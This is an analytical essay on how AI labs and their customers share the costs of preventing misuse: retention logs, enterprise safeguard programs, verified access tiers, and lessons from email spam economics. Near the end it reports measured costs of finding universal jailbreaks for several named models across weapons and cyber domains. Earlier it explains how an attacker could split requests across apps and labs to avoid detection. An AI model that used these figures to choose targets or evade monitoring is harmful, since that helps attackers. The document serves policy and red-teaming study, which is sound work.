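Identifiers also reduce users' privacy, because they let OpenAI link everything one person does in an app. Hashing hides the email address only partly, because anyone who knows the formula and has a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

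### Thirty days of records

Some businesses want AI labs to keep no record of their users. By default, OpenAI stores API customers' prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers can get zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep this content after processing a request. Anthropic stopped offering that option for its most capable models when it introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5.

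Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example of what a lab can miss without records. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Each question could come from an honest administrator. Stolen passwords and API keys pose a similar problem, because each of a thief's requests can look ordinary on its own.

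In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike mandatory retention and that the policy would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

Regulated firms that Anthropic consulted raised practical objections. A bank that lets another company store sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Many regulated firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that these customers objected to who did the reviewing rather than to review itself.

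On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers. A customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send what they find to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing the data, reading and writing it, and moving it out.

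Staff will probably cost much more than storage. Suppose a bank sends a million requests a month, each with about 20,000 tokens, or 80 kilobytes of text. A month's records take up 80 gigabytes. If the cloud provider charges 2 cents per gigabyte for storage and 9 cents per gigabyte to move data out, the bank pays about $220 a month, even if the monitoring reads all 80 gigabytes every day. If the monitoring flags one request in 10,000 and each flag takes half an hour to investigate, the bank also needs 50 hours of staff time, which costs $4,000 at $80 an hour.

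Anthropic controls how sensitive the detector is, but it doesn't pay the people who check for false alarms. Doubling the number of flags would cost this bank another $4,000 a month and Anthropic almost nothing. Still, firms with strict confidentiality rules may prefer checking flags themselves to letting outsiders read their files. Anthropic also makes each part of EFS optional.

### OpenAI's version

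OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, 13 days earlier. Customers with zero retention keep the content on infrastructure they control. In another version, OpenAI stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, as they do in EFS.

The systems seem to differ most in what happens after a flag. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and a customer who disagrees can share the content in an appeal. According to Anthropic's announcement, the customer's own staff handle the follow-up. OpenAI's customers therefore have less control over enforcement, but outsiders have some protection if a customer ignores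 an alert.

OpenAI also makes customers who choose its zero-retention privacy option responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. It can withdraw the option for a particular customer and model after giving written notice. Its staff may then read flagged content when OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Private Safety Processing and EFS are both for businesses. Someone with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription can't use the first, and a company that applies for the second has to meet eligibility rules that Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* does not specify. A small developer that doesn't qualify still has to accept 30 days of data retention on Fable or use another model. Large firms with bargaining power now have a way to avoid most of the loss of privacy, but smaller customers may not.

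The transition also left a gap in protection. In August, Anthropic called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks" that span multiple requests. In September, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until EFS was ready. For those customers, Anthropic went without records it had considered essential, and outside parties bore any added risk. EFS still isn't generally available, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

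### Verified access as screening

Screening is a way to tell people apart when they know something about themselves that the screener doesn't. In this case, an applicant knows whether she is an attacker and the lab doesn't. The lab can offer looser safeguards to people who provide proof that is easy for an honest applicant to get but hard for an attacker. The applicant bears the burden of getting the proof, and the lab can then block fewer of her requests.

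Let *a* be the share of honest applicants who pass the checks, and *b* the share of attackers who pass. If both groups apply at the same rate and send equally many requests, the odds that an approved user's request is malicious are:

$$\text{odds after checks} = \text{odds before checks} \times \frac{b}{a}$$

Suppose one in 1,000 requests for help with a software exploit is malicious. If 95% of honest applicants and 2% of attackers pass verification, about one in 47,000 requests from approved users is malicious. If wrongly blocking a request costs $50 and answering a malicious one would cause $1 million of harm, the lab should block requests with more than about a one-in-20,000 chance of being malicious. It should therefore refuse exploit requests from the public and answer them for approved users, even when the requests are identically worded.

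The argument for screening people is especially strong where software can't reliably judge their requests. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that AI tools for protein design are such a case, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. It proposes a system modeled on banks' customer checks, in which research institutions vouch for their members.

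In cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI both use tiers and require more proof for more dangerous work. OpenAI's program is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | What applicants must show or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Identity or business check, description of work, security controls |
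| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, tighter controls |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | Verification; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware key |
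| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Specialized hacking models and fewer refusals on newer general models | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access requests within two days and Red Team Access requests within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An in-house red team, which attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses, must provide proof of the company's security program and evidence of its own work. Anthropic also requires data retention for the access program unless an organization has an exemption.

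An approved account is valuable to a thief, so the duties continue after approval. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login and no longer allow long-lived API keys. Anthropic's developer platform imposes another penalty on the whole group: an organization that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 seats loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

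OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that companies go through a business check run by Persona, an identity-verification firm. Customers using GPT-6 Cyber normally also have to restrict access to approved internet addresses, and those with zero retention generally have to set up Private Safety Processing. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

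Individuals can meet all the requirements and still gain fairly little. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Sol. Individual users also bear some of the consequences of OpenAI's mistakes. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and told people to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

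### Access for biologists

The life sciences programs are smaller and less open. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and keeps its other safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the first participants had enrolled, in partnership with the US government, but did not say how many.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a program for select institutions with service agreements. Institutions request an application through their account representative. Those approved get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons. Applicants must confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and controls against misuse by insiders. A university probably has both already, but a two-person biotech company might have to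 create them.

Published figures on uptake are incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave 150 more organizations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model in June 2026, bringing the total to about 200. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of an OpenAI announcement, describes an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures don't show how many honest applicants the companies rejected, which is needed to estimate *a*.

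### People who can't prove enough

Screening works poorly for honest people who must spend nearly as much to prove they are legitimate as an attacker would. If an application and the required security controls take 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, a firm with 50 testers spends $80 per tester, while a firm with two spends $2,000 per tester.

Anthropic has a route to Red Team Access for smaller testing firms. A firm without an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw must have been in business for at least a year and have two certified testers. It must also show public information about its services and a recent report, work agreement or client reference. A skilled tester who started her own firm last month would not meet these requirements, even if she had done the same job for ten years at a large company.

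An individual can apply for Defense Access, but that tier doesn't cover break-in tests. OpenAI has no individual route to Red, and it refuses anyone under 18. A biology student may fit one of OpenAI's approved uses, "institutionally supervised scientific education", but only if her university joins the program.

Access can also depend on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organization's legal environment among the grounds for refusal, along with the risk that it could be compelled to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. At its September launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, although Anthropic planned to expand access abroad. In June, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all users partly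 because it couldn't check their nationality, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

Companies that sell security tools also face limits on using these models in their products. OpenAI doesn't let customers use Daybreak in products for outsiders and directs those who want to do so to a separate partner program. Anthropic reviews each service individually and isn't yet accepting products that let a company's own customers prompt the model. A small hospital that depends on an excluded security firm may get weaker protection, even though the hospital never applied for access itself.

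Labs can reduce this problem by sharing a powerful model's results instead of giving access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's own code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The customer can't redirect the model to write an attack, so it has less to prove. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Neither measure does much for someone whose job is to test whether an attack works.

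### What customers know and what they can't see

Customers are well placed to judge some of what happens in their own accounts. If an employee asks how to break into a payroll server, her employer can check whether it approved a test of that server, while Anthropic would have to guess from the text. The employer can also call her, cancel a stolen key or take her off the project. Sending flags to the customer in such cases is sensible as well as cheap for the lab.

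Relying on customers to police their users works less well when the customer has a reason to ignore misuse. A consulting firm that finds a well-paid contractor misusing a model may prefer to end the matter quietly, and the people he planned to attack have no say. The customer can also be a criminal company, which won't report itself. OpenAI's limited signal helps in these cases because OpenAI can still suspend the account. Legal liability might give customers another reason to act.

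Some business customers barely know their users. An app that lets visitors try it without logging in has only a session code to identify them, and a blocked visitor can start another session. Requiring a name and a payment card would help, but it would turn away honest people who wanted to ask one question.

No single customer can detect an attack spread thinly across several companies. Suppose an attacker needs 40 suspicious requests, and each app investigates a user after five. He can send four requests through each of ten apps without being investigated. The lab receives all 40, but it has to recognize that they belong together. User identifiers won't link them if he signs up with different email addresses. Storing each company's records separately makes the requests even harder to compare, unless the lab combines signals from many customers. A lab that knows only the category and severity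 of each alert, as OpenAI does, may see a rise in suspicious activity without seeing that the ten pieces form one plan.

A lab can reasonably ask customers to confirm who their users are and what work they have authorized, but it has to look for patterns across customers itself. Even a lab that does this well can't see requests sent to its rivals. The person in Houze's example could ask ChatGPT about the weakness and Claude about remote access, and neither company would see both requests.

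## How the costs of email spam were divided

Email companies have spent decades dealing with attackers who spread their work across many accounts and providers, and researchers have measured who paid. Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, costs so little to send that a spammer can profit even if almost everyone ignores the messages. Other people pay for the filters and spend time deleting the spam that gets through.

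### About $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that this ratio of costs to revenue, about 100 to 1, was three times the ratio for car theft and at least 100 times the ratio for pollution from cars.

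About $14 billion of the cost was the time people spent on deleting spam. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a campaign site that found the figure unconvincing, reconstructed the calculation. It assumes that 1.2% of 90 billion daily spam messages get past the filters, that each takes five seconds to delete, and that an hour of the reader's time is worth $25. In billions of dollars a year, that gives:

$$0.012 \times 90 \times 365 \times \frac{5}{3600} \times 25 \approx 13.7$$

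Businesses spent about $6.5 billion on anti-spam technology, which made up most of the rest. In *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012), the economist Joshua Gans pointed out that this was roughly the annual revenue of one security company, Symantec, and that the estimate left out what security companies gained from the spending.

The five seconds are a guess. Gans asked around and concluded that one second was more realistic, which cuts the cost of users' time to $2.8 billion and the total to about $9.3 billion. The ratio is then about 46 to 1. Gans also put spammers' revenue at about $300 million, which lowers the ratio to 31 to 1. Other adjustments are harder to quantify. The costs are American while the revenue is worldwide, so counting other countries' costs would raise the ratio. In the other direction, Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that some people want to receive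 spam, at least when it is honest advertising. The ratio is very uncertain, but under any of these assumptions spam cost other people far more than it earned spammers.

Rao and Reiley also estimated that without filters people would get 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. Gans objected that this loss could never happen, because people would stop using email first. He preferred to think of the billions spent on spam as the price of a system that lets strangers write to you.

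### 28 sales from 350 million messages

The revenue estimate relied on work by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied Storm, a network of hijacked home and office computers (a botnet) that sent spam on its operators' orders. The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed these orders to others and changed the links in the spam, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy.

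In 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million pharmacy messages through the researchers' relays. 28 people reached the purchase page, or about one for every 12.5 million messages. The copy of the pharmacy site couldn't take card details, so Kanich and colleagues counted each of these visits as a sale. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88, nearly all of it for "male enhancement" products.

The relays handled only about 1.5% of Storm's network, so the whole campaign probably earned around $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 a day while it was active. At the active rate, it would have earned about $3.5 million in a year. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

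The cost to recipients was much larger. If 1.2% of the 350 million messages reached an inbox and took five seconds each to delete, recipients lost about 5,800 hours, worth $146,000 at $25 an hour. That is over 50 times the revenue, before counting any spending on filters. At one second per message, the loss is still about 11 times the revenue.

The spammers' margins were thin. At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, hiring someone to send this spam would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the revenue it brought in. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. If so, they may have been vulnerable to anything that made sending more expensive.

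### Computing time as postage

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders use computing time for each message instead of paying money. The best-known version is hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and a number together, changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. This can take a huge number of attempts, but the recipient's computer can check the answer with a single hash.

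Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing-list messages, which made up around 40% of legitimate email and would have needed an exemption.

"Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work" first considers a spammer who buys his own machines. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and he wants to earn another $1 a day from it for his labor. At the 2004 price of 0.005 cents per message, each machine has to send 40,000 messages a day, so a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds per message is enough to stop him. But spammers could pass the cost of the puzzles on to their clients, who had once paid 0.1 cents per message and could afford to do so again. With one sale per 33,000 messages, advertising at that price would cost about $33 per sale, and some sellers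 charged $59.95 for fake medicine that cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents, each machine needs to send only 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle has to take 43 seconds to stop the spammer.

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic that spammers would solve the puzzles on hijacked computers. If spammers controlled a million of them, each computer would have to be limited to 250 messages a day for spam to fall to 1% of legitimate email. The table shows how the two limits would have affected about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider.

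| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average honest use | 8 times | 4 times |
| Customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The first limit is 33 times average use, but Laurie and Clayton divided it by four because spammers would choose faster machines than most people own. The hourly limits affect more customers because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people turn on their computers shortly before sending email. A club secretary who writes to 300 members individually would need 3.6 hours of computing at 43 seconds per message, or 29 hours at 346 seconds.

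Hijacking also shifts the cost to the owners of the hijacked computers, who would supply the electricity and processing power. They might never notice if the puzzles ran only while the machines were idle. The spammer's main expense would be taking control of the machines. Honest senders would have to solve the puzzles on their own computers, so they would bear more of the charge than the spammers it was meant for.

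Later versions tried to spare honest senders. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed using existing spam filters to decide who should have to solve a puzzle. If the filter wrongly suspected an honest sender, that sender would lose some computing time instead of the message. Adam Back used hashcash to reduce false positives rather than requiring it from everyone. Both approaches still need a filter, so neither removes the cost of running one.

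### Charging money

Other proposals used real money. With an attention bond, an unknown sender deposits a small sum, and the recipient can keep it if the message wastes her time. A friend with a new address would normally get the money back. A one-cent bond on each of Storm's 350 million messages would have required its operators to deposit $3.5 million. If 4.2 million people had seen the spam and one in 15 had kept the cent, the operators would have lost more than the pharmacy took in.

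But a spammer who can use someone else's computer may also be able to spend the money in that person's email account. The system would need a way to move billions of tiny deposits, and it would achieve little until most senders and recipients had joined.

In 2006, AOL adopted a simpler scheme from a company called Goodmail. Approved senders paid between about a quarter of a cent and one cent per message, and AOL delivered their mail without the usual spam filtering. A charity that wrote to 100,000 supporters every week would have paid at least $13,000 a year. Campaign groups protested that people who couldn't pay would get worse delivery. Goodmail closed in 2011.

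Goodmail's fee could not make spam unprofitable, because ordinary email stayed free. Honest senders paid it to keep spam filters from blocking their mail by mistake. A mailbox company that receives a share of such fees also has less reason to fix its filter's mistakes, since senders would have no reason to pay if the filter were perfect.

### Punishing the neighbors

Blocklists were much more successful. A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam, and a company that receives email can refuse anything from them. Kanich and colleagues followed one that held four to six million addresses at a time. Of the roughly 40,900 Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them get orders to send spam. Half of the others appeared within an hour and a half.

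After a machine appeared on the list, fewer of its messages got through at most of the organizations Storm targeted. But many small organizations seemed to have no effective defense, and together they received a lot of spam.

Blocking an address can hurt people who never sent spam, because several companies may send from one address and some blocklists cover a provider's whole range of addresses. When honest customers' email bounces, they complain or leave, which gives the provider a reason to expel the spammer.

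Blocking works less well against the biggest providers. MIT CSAIL's *The economics of spam* notes that nobody can block Yahoo, Gmail or Hotmail, because too much legitimate email comes from them. Spammers exploited this by breaking into accounts there. A large provider could have thousands of bad customers and still deliver its email, though a single one could be enough to get a small provider blocked.

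Blocklists also pushed spammers toward botnets, which gave them a steady supply of new IP addresses. This moved part of the cost to people with badly protected computers. Sending spam still became more expensive, since botnets take work to build and maintain.

### Three banks

Most spam defenses try to stop messages from arriving, but in *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied everything a spammer needs to get paid. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, identified the businesses behind the sites selling medicine, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders.

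One order began with a Viagra advertisement sent by a botnet. The link used a web address registered in Russia, and the shop and payment page ran on machines in Brazil and Turkey, respectively. The money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from Chennai, India.

Spammers could cheaply replace most of their infrastructure. A new web address cost as little as $1, and a thousand hijacked computers cost between $5 and $200, depending on where they were. Banks were harder to replace. In the study by Levchenko and colleagues, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Setting up a new merchant account took days or weeks, and the quickest providers the researchers found needed at least five days and held back some of the money. When the researchers kept ordering for another four months, only one new bank appeared.

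"Click Trajectories", a 2011 paper, suggested that American card-issuing banks refuse certain online payments to the banks that served spammers. Test purchases could identify a new bank faster than a spammer could open an account there. The card networks already required merchants to use a code for the type of goods they sold. Most of the spam shops used the right code, probably because Visa fined banks heavily for disguising risky sales. The refusals could therefore target online pharmacies, for example, without cutting off a bank's other customers. An honest pharmacy at the same bank would still have lost its American buyers.

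Under this plan, card companies and banks would do most of the work, although they neither send spam nor run mailboxes. The plan would also do nothing about spam that makes money without a sale, such as messages that steal passwords or spread malware.

### Why filtering by large mailbox companies won

Mailbox providers took on most of the work of filtering spam, and a few large ones came to dominate. Their customers are the people who receive the spam, and they can switch providers if too much of it gets through or if the filter keeps hiding emails they want. Because a provider can lose business from both kinds of error, it has a reason to balance them roughly as its users would.

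The spam folder makes filtering mistakes less harmful because users can recover messages from it. A filter can therefore move a message there on weaker evidence than it would need to delete it. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues found that Hotmail refused most of the Storm botnet's spam, while Gmail accepted a lot of it and then filed it as junk. Gmail users can also mark a message as "not spam", which helps later messages from that sender reach the inbox.

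Recovering a wrongly filtered message doesn't help if it comes too late, as when a job offer sits in the spam folder until the deadline has passed. A rejected message produces an error that the sender might notice, but a message in the spam folder looks to her as if it arrived normally.

Large email providers can filter spam better because users' reports protect other users. Suppose a spam campaign reaches one mailbox in 100, one recipient in 100 reports it, and the filter needs 50 reports to recognize it. A provider with 100 million mailboxes receives a million copies and can block the campaign after about 5,000 people have seen it. A provider with 100,000 mailboxes receives only 1,000 copies and gets about ten reports, so its filter never recognizes the campaign. The smaller provider can buy blocklists or filters, but it then depends on other companies' data.

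Fixed costs favor large mailbox companies, just as they favor large AI labs. Reiley and Rao concluded that such economies of scale had helped to concentrate email in a few companies. Gans concluded from this that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo had no reason to fight spam harder than their users demanded, because they gained market share when spam made it hard to compete with them. Security firms, which he compared to arms dealers, would lose business if spam disappeared.

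Spam probably became less attractive for reasons besides better filters. Fortune's *Why email spam is on the decline* (2013) reports that spam's share of email fell to 72.1% in 2012, the lowest in five years. The security company Kaspersky attributed the drop to cheap legal advertising. It estimated that getting one person to click on a link cost $4.45 by spam and about 10 cents with a Facebook ad, which gave merchants who only wanted customers a good reason to stop spamming.

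### Rules for bulk senders

Once a few companies controlled most personal mailboxes, they could tell everyone else how to send email. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring senders to prove where their messages came from.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* require every sender to use at least one of two checks, SPF or DKIM. SPF is a public list of the machines allowed to send email for a domain. DKIM is a digital signature that shows the domain's owner sent the message. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must use both, plus DMARC, a published instruction to receivers on how to handle messages that fail the checks. These bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click.

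Google wants fewer than 0.1% of a sender's messages reported as spam, and never 0.3% or more. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a bulk sender above 0.3% can't get help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. A sender that reaches 5,000 messages in one day is permanently classed as a bulk sender, so a school district could become one by sending a single urgent notice to its students' parents.

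Enforcement was gradual at first. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Google kept the same rules but began to delay or reject more of the messages that broke them. Those rules are still in force. Yahoo's rules are similar, but it doesn't publish a volume threshold, according to Egressif's *Yahoo & AOL Sender Requirements*, last checked in June 2026. Palisade, another email company, says Yahoo gives senders two days to process an unsubscribe request. Microsoft followed with its own requirements in May 2025.

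DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026) reports that 30.4% of the 5.49 million domains it scanned had published a DMARC record, and that 6.0% had a policy of rejecting messages that failed. The company calls this a compliance gap, but the figures don't measure how many senders are breaking the rules. Many domains send little or no bulk email, and Google accepts a DMARC record with a policy of taking no action.

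### What honest senders still pay

Passing SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks makes a sender easier to identify and gives its domain a reputation to lose, but spammers can set these up too, so passing doesn't show that a message is wanted. Honest senders have to do the same work, and it costs about the same whether they have a thousand readers or a million. If setup and testing take eight hours at $80 an hour, a club with 1,000 members spends 64 cents per member, while a shop with a million customers spends less than a tenth of a cent per customer.

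The complaint limit is also riskier for small senders. Suppose one reader in 1,000 typically reports a newsletter as spam. If it goes to 50,000 people, the sender can expect about 50 complaints and will almost never get the 150 needed to reach the 0.3% limit. If it goes to 500 people, two complaints exceed the limit, and that will happen by chance in about 9% of mailings. Google says a consistently low rate makes a sender more resilient to occasional spikes, which should soften the effect.

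New senders have to increase their volume slowly. Google advises them to start with a small number of engaged readers and watch for errors as they add more, because a sudden jump can lead to limits on their sending or a worse reputation. A new shop can't simply announce its opening to 20,000 people who asked to hear from it, although an established competitor could send the same message to that many people.

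Many small senders hire an email service to deal with all this, but they may then share an internet address with its other clients. One client's spam can damage the reputation of everyone at that address, and they all have to stop sending when the address reaches Google's limit. Google holds the service responsible for its clients and tells it to remove spammers immediately. OpenAI creates similar pressure when it suspends whole organizations, except that clients of an email service usually don't know who else uses their address.

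Small senders have little bargaining power because they aren't the mailbox provider's customers. Gmail can lose users if it filters out too many emails they want, but a user may never learn that a newsletter didn't arrive.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Email spam is a good guide to some kinds of AI misuse. Someone who uses a model to write scam messages has to send millions to find a few victims, just as any other spammer does. At that volume, small costs add up and the traffic forms patterns, and the scammer eventually has to collect money.

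Other attackers need to succeed only once. At Storm's sales rate, a charge of one cent per message would cost a spammer about $125,000 for each $100 sale. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon might send 100 versions of his request, which would cost him $1 at the same price per message. A charge would therefore have to be much larger than email postage to deter him.

If a filter on an AI model misses 1.2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 70% chance of getting through at least once. A spammer who sends 100 messages through a filter with the same error rate gets about one into an inbox and will almost certainly earn nothing. Real attempts on an AI model aren't independent, since a good filter may catch every version of the same request, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

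Most missed spam messages do very little harm. One that wastes five seconds of the recipient's time costs about 3.5 cents at $25 an hour. Email companies can accept a miss rate of around 1% because the harm from a billion misses is still mostly wasted time. The same rate may be far too high for an AI system if a missed request could contribute to an attack that kills people. Even in email, a forged invoice sent to one accountant can cost her company millions, and neither postage nor a limit on bulk sending would do much to stop it.

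Pressure on payments and cheaper legal alternatives work only on people who want to make money. A bank can cut off a seller of fake watches, or he can buy Facebook ads instead of sending spam, but someone who wants to damage a power grid may have nothing to sell.

The spam folder is perhaps the hardest part of email for AI labs to copy. Gmail can let users open filtered messages because the filter is there to protect them. If an AI lab let users override a misuse filter, attackers would override it. When a filter withholds an answer from a biologist, falling back to a weaker model recovers part of it. Verified access lets some people get the rest, but they have to prove who they are first.

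Prompt injection is closer to email spam because in both cases the filter protects the user from a stranger's text. An agent could set aside a suspicious web page and let the user decide whether to use it. The danger is that the filter misses a planted instruction and the agent carries it out before anyone has looked at it. A spam message that reaches the inbox still has to persuade a person to click and pay.

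## Making attacks more expensive

Spammers drop campaigns that cost more than they earn, and someone who attacks an AI model faces the same test. He gives up when success would cost more than it is worth to him, or when another tool would get him what he wants for less. The expected cost of one success is:

$$E = \frac{c + B}{p}$$

Here *c* is the cost of one attempt, including tokens, computing and the attacker's own time. *B* is the expected loss from bans, which is the chance that the lab bans his account after an attempt, multiplied by the cost of replacing it. *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, he needs 1/*p* of them on average, so a lab that halves *p* doubles his cost.

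Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, one in 100 leads to a ban, a new account costs $5, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. *B* is then 5 cents, and a success costs the attacker $70 on average. A better filter that halves the success rate doubles that cost to $140. With the original filter, an identity check that raises the price of a new account to $500 brings the cost of a success to $5,020. Bans can therefore raise an attacker's costs more than filters can, but only where accounts are hard to replace. Honest newcomers also have to pass the identity check.

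Labs have made progress on *p*. In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every unrefused request counts as a success, the success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, so each success takes nearly five times as many attempts.

The formula needs another term for universal jailbreaks, because someone who has found one can use it again. If the search costs *F* and he sends *n* successful requests before the lab fixes the weakness, each success costs:

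$$\frac{F}{n} + \frac{c + B}{p}$$

By then *p* is high, so most of his cost is in the search.

### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the AI safety research group FAR.AI, estimated *F* for four leading models in July 2026 (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak methods, and an experienced tester chose 500 more. They counted a combination as universal if it got detailed harmful answers to at least 75% of 72 test requests in one of five subjects.

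The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Of the tester's 500 choices, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither the random combinations nor the tester's choices included a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of those 63 may be near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find the first one, correcting for near-copies. They modeled a frugal attacker, who tries each combination on eight requests and sends the remaining 95 requests of the full test only if at least half of those eight succeed, and a blind attacker, who sends all 103 requests for every combination. If one combination in ten passes the quick check, the frugal attacker sends an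 average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination, about a sixth as many as the blind one.

| Model | Attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Frugal | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5 | Blind | $719 | Over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Frugal | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
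| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blind | $3,300 | Over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Either | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Either | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, used when the random search finds no successful attack. A thousand failures show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at most about three in 1,000. The bound therefore depends on how much testing the team did, and the true cost of breaking Fable 5 could be far higher. The figure also doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally strong.

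The results for Grok and Gemini in biology are less certain than they look because the automated grader missed a third of the biology answers that human reviewers counted as jailbroken. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The same method found ten biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so it can detect at least some. The results for Claude and GPT are better supported because the reviewers read 100 answers from an earlier version of each and found none jailbroken.

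All these prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and pays only for tokens. In the formula, *c* excludes the attacker's time and *B* is zero, so a real attacker without the software would probably pay more. But the test used only fixed attacks, and a method that adapts to the model's responses might find a weakness that all 1,500 combinations missed. Timm and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare models, not as absolute prices for every kind of attacker.

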